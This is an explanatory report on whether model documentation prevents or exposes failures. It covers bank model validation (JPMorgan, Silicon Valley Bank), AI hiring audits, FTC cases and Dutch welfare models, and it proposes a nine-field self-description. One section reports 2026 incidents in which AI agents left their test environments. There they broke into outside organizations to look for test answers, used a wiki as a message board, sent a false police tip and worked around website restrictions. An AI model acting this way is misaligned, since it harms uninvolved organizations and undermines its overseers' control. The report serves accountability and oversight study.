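The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. An employer can argue that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters make the decisions and treat the software's score as one factor among many. The bank's claim that "a person reviews every refusal of credit" could support the same argument if it were about job applicants. An outsider cannot test the argument without knowing how much weight recruiters give the score. Employers whose audits would look bad have the strongest reason to decide that they don't need one, so the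 published audits may show less bias than is typical.

Even a published audit can hide a problem. Its main figure is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. The city lets a software vendor combine data from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that this blurs the differences between jobs and even between employers. An invented example shows how:

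| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Job B | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The combined audit would report perfect equality, although the software favors men for one job and women for the other.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

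The city had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from the comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants could rarely help because many did not know that software had screened them. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that the city received only two complaints in two years and that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right office.

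DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agency has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. Better inspections should catch more violations, but an inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website still has to find out what software the employer uses and how recruiters use it. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem by making providers register a system with a listed use even if they consider it exempt. New York could similarly require every employer that uses hiring software to disclose it and, if the employer decides the law does not apply, to explain why.

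## Bank models that failed under the 2011 guidance

Publishing a document, or even filling in every field, does not ensure that anyone acts on it. When a model fails, its documents can have played one of four parts:

- Somebody read them and stopped the failure before it did harm.
- An outsider used them to expose the failure.
- Investigators used them afterward to prove who was at fault.
- The documents existed, but the failure went unnoticed.

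The validation report shows that the bank's scoring model has an AUC of only 0.62 for the self-employed. If a manager reads it and sends those applications to a loan officer instead, this prevents harm. A journalist who obtains the report can use it to expose the problem. If a court orders the bank to hand it over three years later, it proves that the bank knew. The report has no effect while it sits in a folder, but it can go unread for years and still become evidence.

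Banks have the longest record to examine because SR 11-7 has called for documentation, validation and effective challenge since April 2011. Investigators have published unusually detailed accounts of two later failures.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The London branch of its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. One trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale.

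A US Senate subcommittee investigated, and its chairman, Carl Levin, summarized the findings for bank regulators in the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013). Between January and March 2012, the face value of the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

The bank limited such trading partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in one day in ordinary markets. If the 95% VaR is $100 million, losses should exceed $100 million on about one day in 20, but VaR doesn't show by how much. The whale portfolio lost $415 million on one day and $570 million on another.

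In January the trades pushed the office's VaR over its limits. The bank then switched to a new VaR model that measured much less risk, but it kept the old limits, according to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2013). The traders could therefore take more risk without exceeding them. The Senate subcommittee's full report found that the office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million.

A lower figure does not prove manipulation, since staff thought the old model overstated the risk, and a better model may well give a lower number. But if the new model halves the measured risk of the same positions, a limit of $100 million allows larger positions than before. The bank could have lowered the limits to match, or run both models side by side for a few months.

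In January 2013, the bank's own task force described how the model was developed and reviewed. The developer had never built a VaR model before and worked for the office whose risk the model would measure. Staff ran the model by copying data from one spreadsheet to another by hand. The internal reviewers called this process "error prone" but approved the model with an action plan for the office to automate the calculation. Nobody checked whether it had done so. The reviewers had also required only limited back-testing. The task force thought that pressure to finish quickly may have made them more tolerant of the flaws.

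Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that an error in one formula in the manual process lowered the VaR. To measure how much a price had moved, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new prices, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a price rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would have given 10/210, or 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every movement the formula measured. The task force could not determine exactly how much this lowered the total VaR, partly because the error may not have affected every instrument.

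Another of the bank's models gave a much better warning. The comprehensive risk measure estimated how much a portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress, at a 99% confidence level. The estimate more than tripled in less than seven weeks, reaching $6.3 billion by the end of February. A senior risk manager in the investment office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The head of the team that built the model defended it, explaining that the office had added $33 billion of new derivatives during those weeks. The risk manager later told the Senate that the prediction had been accurate.

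The model's $6.3 billion estimate was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, because the model estimated a bad case and did not forecast the actual loss. The sudden increase in the estimate was more useful. The Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs points out that this warning came early enough to prevent the very large trades of late March.

Public documents did not expose the problem either. Rival traders noticed the positions, and the press reported on them in early April. A week later, JPMorgan published an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office without mentioning the new model. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

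The OCC's order found the bank's model risk management inadequate, along with its oversight, risk management, valuation controls and internal audit. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order told it to comply with the 2011 guidance and to:

- use templates so that a model was sufficiently documented before it went to the reviewers
- give reviewers explicit authority to challenge developers, and stop them from relying unduly on what developers told them
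- keep a list of unapproved models, with a plan for dealing with each one
- have someone other than the developer or user test the riskier spreadsheets used to check valuations

In September the OCC (2013) also fined the bank $300 million.

The model's documents therefore served mainly to prove fault afterward. The reviewers had recorded the important weakness but let the bank use the model before the office fixed it, and nobody noticed the formula error until after the losses. SR 11-7 was only nine months old at the time, so the bank may not have fully adopted it, but the OCC had been recommending independent validation since 2000.

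### Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate model

Silicon Valley Bank had more than a decade to adopt the guidance before it failed on March 10, 2023. It served mainly technology and life science companies, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as their deposits grew. It invested much of that money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

The bank measured this danger in two ways. Its model projected net interest income about a year ahead. Net interest income is what a bank earns on loans and bonds minus what it pays for deposits and borrowing. The bank also measured economic value of equity, which is the present value of everything it owns minus the present value of everything it owes, and so also captures losses that would emerge over many years.

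The second measure depends heavily on how long the bank assumes depositors will keep their money in accounts that pay little or no interest. Most can withdraw it at any time, but if many leave it there for years while market rates rise, the bank has a cheap source of funds, which offsets some of the loss on its bonds. Modelers express this assumption as the deposits' duration, roughly the percentage by which the deposits' value changes when rates move by one percentage point.

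Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets with a duration of 5 and $90 million of deposits, which leaves $10 million of equity. Its policy is that a one-point rise in rates must not cost more than 30% of that equity.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of assets | Fall in value of deposits | Loss of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $0.9 million | $4.1 million (41%) |
| 3 | $5 million | $2.7 million | $2.3 million (23%) |

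Changing the assumption from 1 to 3 brings the bank back within its limit, although it still owns the same bonds and owes the same deposits.

Silicon Valley Bank did much the same thing in April 2022, when it assumed a longer duration for its deposits, relying on a consultant's study and its own analysis. It had exceeded its limits on economic value on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the review it published in April 2023, calls the change "poorly supported". The bank had little historical data, its deposits had grown very recently, and rising rates tend to make customers move their money sooner. The change brought the bank back within its limits only briefly, because rates kept rising and customers moved into accounts that paid interest.

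The bank was also removing hedges that would have protected it against higher rates, because management was more worried about falling rates. Its income model seemed to support this by predicting that higher rates would increase net interest income. The model had the direction wrong, and in October 2022 management told supervisors that income would fall in the fourth quarter. Back-testing might have revealed the error sooner, but the bank did none.

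The bank's risk managers worked with the business more than they challenged it. From December 2020 onward, internal auditors reported that the interest-rate models had incorrect data and poor governance, but they lacked the standing to get these problems fixed. The board's risk committee heard about the exceeded limits, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did.

### What the supervisors had noted

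Examiners had seen many of these problems:

| When | What supervisors saw or did |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 examinations | They saw the exceeded limits and the lack of back-testing, but gave only advice or verbal comments |
| Late 2021 | An internal report mentioned that the bank was over its limits on economic value |
| January 2022 | The bank told them it was considering a longer duration for deposits, which did not match its experience |
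| April 2022 | The bank presented a list of its own weaknesses, including limited scenarios and poor data checks; they recorded no concerns |
| June 2022 | A special report listed it among the banks with the largest unrealized losses relative to capital |
| November 2022 | They issued a formal notice that the bank's interest-rate simulations were unreliable, and planned to lower its rating for market risk |

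The bank failed before supervisors had sent the lower rating. One examiner had two to three weeks to review interest-rate risk and investments, sometimes along with liquidity and model risk. In 2022, supervisors postponed a closer examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023.

On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and management expected them to withdraw over $100 billion the day after. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to a summary reposted by beSpacific.

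An honest deposit assumption alone would not have saved the bank. It would still have had to sell bonds or buy hedges, and most of its deposits were uninsured, which made a run more likely. The Federal Reserve blames the failure on several causes, including its own slow supervision and weaker rules for banks of that size. The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work, but its inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also found that management had pursued growth without adequate controls.

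The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) argued in Senate testimony that supervisors had concentrated on the wrong things. He said virtually all their recommendations concerned model processes and procedures for setting limits, and none addressed the bank's actual funding or interest-rate risk. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, but a bank can spend months improving its policy documents while its bonds lose value.

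As at JPMorgan, the documents were mainly useful for proving fault afterward. Managers, a board committee and examiners all knew that the bank had been over the limit for years, but nobody with the power to make it reduce its risk used that power. The error in the income model went unnoticed until the autumn before the failure.

Both banks also responded to exceeding a limit by adopting a model or assumption that showed less risk. A validator who asks only whether the new method is defensible may approve such a change. The validator should also ask who requested it, whether that person is over a limit, and whether the limit still makes sense under the new method.

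### Failures that somebody prevented

Examples of prevention are harder to document. Examiners did conclude that Silicon Valley Bank's model was unreliable, after comparing its predictions with the bank's results. But they sent the notice in November 2022, four months before the bank failed, which was too late to help.

The Federal Reserve's stress tests provide a better example. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to Citigroup's capital plan, even though the bank had enough capital to pass the numerical test, partly because of weaknesses in how it projected its revenue and losses in a crisis. The objection blocked a planned dividend increase and share buyback. This may have prevented harm, but no crisis followed soon afterward to test Citigroup's projections. The Federal Reserve largely stopped making public objections of this kind in 2019.

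Validators inside banks probably prevent more failures than examiners do, since they see models earlier. The OCC observed in 2000 that banks often found material errors in vendor models, which is some evidence for this, but the observation is old and includes no numbers.

### Confidential examinations

Most evidence of successful validation never becomes public. Under federal rules, banks may not publish their examination reports or ratings without permission. Formal enforcement orders, such as the one against JPMorgan, are public, but the notices in which examiners tell a bank to correct a problem normally are not. Outsiders know what examiners told Silicon Valley Bank only because it collapsed and the Federal Reserve released the file. They know about JPMorgan's model review because a Senate subcommittee obtained internal emails and the bank published its own report.

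Secrecy may make a bank franker with examiners, since its competitors and depositors cannot read what it tells them. It also guards against runs, which news of a bad rating could start. But it means that the public record consists largely of disasters, because a model that validators reject before use causes no loss for a court or legislature to investigate.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Assume that one in 20 seriously flawed models in use eventually causes a public scandal:

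| | Weak validators | Strong validators |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed models developed | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Stopped before use | 100 (10%) | 8,100 (90%) |
| Put into use | 900 | 900 |
| Public scandals | 45 | 45 |

An outsider sees 45 scandals either way and cannot tell whether validators stopped 10% of the flawed models or 90%.

The JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank cases show that a bank can have documents and reviewers in place and still suffer a very large loss. They don't show how often that happens, whether banks would have lost more without the guidance, or whether SR 26-2, which asks for less documentation, will lead to more failures.

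Comparing banks that validate thoroughly with banks that don't would not show whether thorough validation reduces losses. Banks with complicated, risky models tend to employ more validators, so thorough validation could appear to go with larger losses even if it reduced them. Researchers could compare FDIC-supervised banks, which did not come under SR 11-7 until 2017, with other banks in the years before, but most FDIC-supervised banks were small and probably relied less on complex models. The 2026 change may offer a better comparison, because banks just below the $30 billion line now face much weaker expectations than banks just above it. Researchers could track how well the two groups' models predict defaults, but they would need each bank's predictions as well as its losses, and the predictions are in the confidential files.

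## AI systems that failed despite a description

Outsiders can test many AI products without access to confidential files, so the public record on AI is less one-sided than the record on bank models. It includes cases where problems were prevented, exposed, proved to be someone's fault, or missed. Problems exposed by outsiders are the easiest to document, as the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model showed.

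### Workado and IntelliVision

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has brought two cases against companies whose advertised descriptions did not match their products.

Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC announced that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado had said it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing.

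Anyone with a few dozen texts of known origin could have run the test. On 50 texts, a tool that is right 98% of the time would score below 40 less than once in a million tests, while a tool that is right 53% of the time would score about 27.

Workado claimed that its AI-text detector was 98% accurate. The FTC reported 53%, which contradicts the claim under either of the agency's two accounts of the test. The press release gives 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, while the legal notice, the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), gives it as the accuracy on AI-generated text. An FTC official said the product did no better than a coin toss, but if the test contained only AI-generated text, it did not measure how often the tool flags human writing as AI-generated. A tool that detected 53% of AI texts and flagged only 2% of human ones would be much better than a coin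 toss.

The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the order to August 28, 2025. The proposed order also required the company to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop.

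IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security systems. Between 2018 and 2024 it advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and training on "millions of faces", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people and variants it generated from those images.

If IntelliVision had made 20 variants of each person's image, it would have had two million images, which it might have called two million faces. But a customer would expect millions of faces to mean millions of people, because software learns much less about human variety from altered copies than from photos of different people. Only someone who knew how the company had assembled its data could have discovered that the images were variants.

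The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim about bias, so it did not have to prove that the software treated any group worse. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory that tests such software, undermined the company's claims. The FTC's order became final in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). The order prohibits the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing to support them.

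This approach also works on claims that nobody can check as worded. The bank's statement that its scoring model "does not discriminate" is hard to prove false because the bank can choose a favorable definition. But an investigator can use the bank's records to determine whether it tested the model for discrimination before publishing the statement.

Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. IntelliVision had been making its claims for about six years, which suggests that advertising law can be a slow way to correct a description.

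### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Two Dutch cities let outsiders see much more of their AI systems than an advertisement would show. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they were breaking the rules, and investigated those with high scores. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, knowledge of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions.

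In 2021, Rotterdam's court of audit warned that model inputs such as language skills could produce biased results. The city stopped using the model that year. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model, its code and its training data, which covered 12,707 past investigations. They published their findings in 2023.

The journalists ran the model on their own computers, so they could calculate scores for invented people and change one trait at a time. Being a woman, being young, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The model registered only whether certain caseworker comments existed, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. A list of inputs would have mentioned the comments, but probably not that their content made no difference.

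These experiments show how the model calculated its scores, but they cannot show how often each group broke the rules, because the city did not choose everyone in its data at random. A bank that knows nothing about the applicants it refused has the same problem.

The auditors' warning was the main reason the model was stopped, although it came after four years of use. The journalists gained access and ran their tests too late to prevent harm, but their work turned a general concern about bias into specific findings that others could examine.

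Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. It used only 15 characteristics, and the developers left out nationality, sex and age. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw got access to several versions of the model and its results, and reported on it in 2025.

In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though it did not use nationality. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training, which reduced the gap. In 2023 the city ran a pilot of about three months on roughly 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did not reduce the number of investigations or find problem applications better than caseworkers did, and the city ended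 the project that November.

Smart Check is the clearest case of prevention among these AI systems, and the pilot contributed more to that outcome than the documents did. Someone who read the file just before the pilot would have learned that the developers had found a bias and corrected it, which was true of the old data. Only testing the model on new applicants could reveal that the correction did not carry over to them. The documents still helped, because the city had planned the comparison in advance and could not easily call the pilot a success afterward. Stopping was also easier because the city had spent only roughly half a million euros and no welfare office yet depended on the model.

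### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organizations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Developers run such tests to learn how much damage a model could do, so they switch off some of the usual safeguards and rely on a sealed test environment to contain the model.

In July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The models had escaped from a test environment and gone to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI says its security team had also noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two teams made contact.

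Hugging Face's early account of the breach was far more detailed than OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with seven bullet points from OpenAI, whose models had carried out the breach. OpenAI had promised a full technical report and published it in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

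OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. A test environment that Anthropic and an outside partner believed was sealed had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic took two days to find all three incidents, the earliest from April. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

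In August, Anthropic found a set of runs that it had missed in its search, and one of them contained a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. It found them while collecting records to hand over to the evaluation group METR, which had not yet begun its investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

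Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude submitted forms it should not have and worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

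Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide on July 18. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police had not known about the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

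| Incident | Who discovered it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face and, by its own account, OpenAI | Mid-July; OpenAI named its models on July 21 |
| Claude models in three organizations' systems | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | July 30 |
| Claude Mythos 5's unapproved actions in a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test | August 4 |
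| An early Claude Opus 4.6's attack in January | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | September 9 |
| The false police tip | Anthropic | October 9 |

The British case is the only one in the table that an outside tester discovered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude went beyond the test's intended limits in ways that affected real people and organizations.

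For most of the others, the public depends on companies to search their own records and publish what they find. Victims can't be relied on to notice an incident, since neither the Philadelphia police nor the two organizations Anthropic first reached had noticed. The police could confirm the tip from their own records. Outsiders can check very little of the rest, because Anthropic's October report did not name the organizations involved. Anthropic withheld the names partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

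### What the system cards had disclosed

Anthropic's system cards had described milder versions of the behavior. Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' login details in a way Anthropic considered reckless. In the summer's incidents, Anthropic sees the same tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, and the same willingness to risk harm to finish it.

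A careful reader could have learned from the cards that Claude sometimes behaved recklessly, but not that it might attack a real company. Anthropic did not know this either, since its tests before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. It had never run a test that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no permitted solution. When it later ran one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models took harmful actions in about 30%. All the runs were simulated, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

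Before the breach, the UK AI Security Institute had published evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long and complex cyber operations. This evidence showed what the model could do when asked, but not whether it would attack someone outside the exercise. Axios reported that OpenAI also had internal warning signs weeks before the breach, but these could not help readers outside the company.

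Some of the models may have had no public description. One of OpenAI's two was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and one of Anthropic's was an internal research model. Companies publish system cards when they release a model, so the cards would not have covered these two. Even a released model's card cannot include what the company discovers a year later. Anthropic presents its October report as part of an effort to publish more often between releases.

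Reports written after an incident can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this on the written reasoning of the model involved, Mythos 5, which repeatedly contained this claim. Researchers then replayed the run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

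The scope of a reassuring statement also matters. On August 31, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources in evaluations run "inside our sandbox tooling". A sandbox is a sealed test environment. The summer's incidents involved an outside partner's environment, so the statement can be true without covering them.

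The system cards therefore did little to prevent or expose these failures. They and the companies' internal records may still help prove fault. In October the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents, in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

### When the EU found out

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. Neither OpenAI nor the European Commission appears to have published the date of any earlier private notice, and no date is public for a report from Anthropic.

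A separate case shows why the date of an incident report matters. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed two days later that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. The Commission can compare when OpenAI learned of the incident with when it reported it, but outsiders can't. The Act also does not define how long a delay must be to count as "undue".

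Euronews reported that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. There is no public list of what was missing, but the office's questions offer some clues. According to Constantin, the AI Office asked developers in its first requests whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Officials also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU. They could not have learned this from Anthropic's July report, which does not name the three organizations or their countries.

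Whether a company volunteers the documents or supplies them in response to a formal request may matter as much as what they contain. A company that volunteers information chooses what to include, but it can be fined for an incomplete or misleading reply to a formal request.

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He considered it a stretch to argue that a company has put an agent into service if it escapes from a test, and he thought lawmakers had never imagined the problem.

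An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits the text of the exemption better, at least for unreleased models, but it is weaker for a model already on sale. OpenAI described only one of its two models as "pre-release", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available when it took part in the breach. The Commission could then argue that OpenAI had failed to assess the risks of a product on the market, wherever the failure occurred.

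The drawback of the Commission's reading is that a company could not tell in advance whether the Act covered a test, because the same experiment would be exempt if the model stayed contained and regulated if it escaped. Scannell's reading would leave a serious gap, because the most capable models would be exempt while their safeguards are switched off.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that both companies signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to reporting serious incidents. That commitment may lead the companies to cooperate, but a voluntary code cannot determine what the Act covers.

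### No known catches by Chinese or EU files

No public case appears to exist in which a Chinese filing or an EU technical file revealed a failure in an AI system. This is not evidence against the EU technical file for high-risk systems, because no provider has to write one before December 2027. Providers of general-purpose models have had to keep documentation since August 2025, but the AI Office could not demand it until August 2026, after the summer's breaches had happened.

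China's filing process for generative AI is older and includes official tests, so it has had more chances to catch problems. Officials probably found unsafe answers in some of the models they tested repeatedly before approval, mostly ones that broke the content rules. But the regulator publishes only successful filings, and a company that has fixed its model has no reason to publicize what was wrong with it.

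Suppose officials had used the filing to catch 50 serious failures, and each had a 1% chance of becoming public. There would still be a 61% chance that none had become public. Since there would also be no public cases if the filing had caught nothing, their absence is only weak evidence about whether the filing works.

The lack of reported failures is equally weak evidence that approved services are safe. Chinese users and journalists may not know that a failure came from an AI model. The EU's scientific advisers worry that many incidents at leading AI companies go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report. A regulator could provide much better evidence by publishing how many descriptions it rejected or sent back each year and for what kinds of fault, without naming companies.

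## What a self-description should contain

The record of failures is too patchy to prove that one kind of document works better than another. The case for a particular kind rests instead on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Readers act on a self-description. Officials approve a service, a bank buys a model and applicants hand over personal details partly because of it.
2. Readers can rely on a claim only if someone could show it to be false.
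3. Each claim should therefore carry its own test, meaning that the author states how to check it and what result would contradict it.

Readers can learn more from a claim that can be checked, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70% of lenders have a sound scoring model. Any lender can write that its model's accuracy is "appropriate", so a reader should still put the chance of a sound model at 70%. Now suppose that lenders can publish an AUC that an examiner could recompute, and that 90% of lenders with sound models but only 20% of the others would risk publishing a good one. The chance that a lender with a good published AUC has a sound model is then 0.63/(0.63 + 0.06), or 91%.

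Somebody has to run the test often enough that a dishonest author worries about being caught, but it does not have to be the reader. If nobody ever ran it, unsound lenders could publish good figures as freely as sound ones, and the chance that a lender with good figures is sound would fall back to 70%.

### Nine fields

Applied to a whole document, the argument produces nine fields. The last column shows which of the three regimes already ask for something similar.

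| Field | Form of the claim | Who can check it, and how | Regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | We run this dated version, from this source, with these changes | Validators, from request logs; the seller must prove what runs on its servers | EU; China in part |
| Purpose and excluded uses | Use it for A but not for B | Auditors, by looking for B in the usage records | All three, more clearly for purpose than for exclusions |
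| Data | We trained it on N records from this source and period, chosen by this rule | Validators, by counting and sampling the records or retraining the model | All three |
| Performance | On these people, in this period, it scored X on this measure, with this margin of error | Anyone with the model and the test data, by repeating the test | EU and US; China only for the safety of answers |
| Known failures | It does badly on this group or task, with this result | Testers, by trying that group or task; auditors, from complaints | EU and US; China in part |
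| Safeguards | It stopped K of N attempts of this kind and wrongly blocked J of M harmless requests | Outside testers, with their own requests | China, with pass marks; EU, without them |
| Procedures | This person does this by this deadline and records it here | Auditors, by sampling the records and trying out the procedure | All three in part |
| What nobody tested | We did not test this, for this reason | Auditors, by comparing the tests with the intended uses | None directly |
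| Expiry | This description lapses on this date, or if this changes | Validators, by comparing the current model with the one described | All three expect updates or new checks, but none sets a general trigger |

The regimes are weakest on the last two fields. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC come close to asking what has not been tested, but only when a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete. In that case, they suggest telling the people concerned about the model's limitations. The Chinese standard lets a company mark a requirement "not applicable", which is different from admitting that it did not run a test.

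The European Union's Annex IV is a useful guide to when a description should expire. It covers "pre-determined changes" and the technical means of keeping the system compliant after them. A bank could likewise list changes that do not void its description, such as a yearly recalibration that does not change how borrowers are ranked. Model cards are a less useful precedent. Of the three documentation frameworks that Puhlfürß and colleagues compared, only IBM's FactSheets included a question about how developers keep a model accurate over time.

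### The bank's description, rewritten

With these fields, the bank could replace its seven sentences as follows:

1. The chat calls version 3 of model X, dated May 12, 2026, from the seller's own service. We add instructions but have not trained the model further. Each week we compare its answers with a sample we saved in June 2026. We rely on the seller's word for what runs under that name.
2. We trained version 4 of the scoring model on 1,203,418 of the 1,497,902 loans we made from 2015 to 2024, leaving out 294,484 business loans. On December 31, 2025 we recorded whether each borrower had fallen at least 90 days behind within 12 months. Our validators hold a hash of the data.
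3. On all 60,000 personal loans we made from January to June 2025, none of which we used in training, the AUC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.82). Within 12 months, 1,800 borrowers fell at least 90 days behind. For self-employed borrowers the AUC was 0.62, so a loan officer decides their applications without the score. The test does not cover applicants we refused.
4. Among borrowers in that test who repaid, the model would have refused 7.0% of men and 6.1% of women. Before the test we set two percentage points as the largest acceptable gap. We did not compare ethnic groups, because we do not record ethnicity.
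5. In October 2026 the chat refused 380 of 400 harmful requests in their original wording and 308 in all five wordings we tried. It wrongly refused 12 of 400 harmless ones. An outside tester wrote half of the requests.
6. A loan officer opens every application that the model refuses before we send the decision, and the system logs the officer, the time and the outcome. In September 2026 our auditors planted 20 obviously wrong refusals, and the officers corrected 18.
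7. Staff test the chat every month, the head of online lending can switch it off, and we investigate every complaint within ten days. Our auditors check the records twice a year.

The original also had nothing on excluded uses, gaps in testing or expiry, so the bank should add three items:

8. The score is for new personal loans. Staff may not use it for mortgages or business loans.
9. Nobody has tested the chat in any language but English.
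10. This description lapses on June 30, 2027, or earlier if we retrain the scoring model, the seller changes model X, or the AUC for a quarter's loans falls below 0.78.

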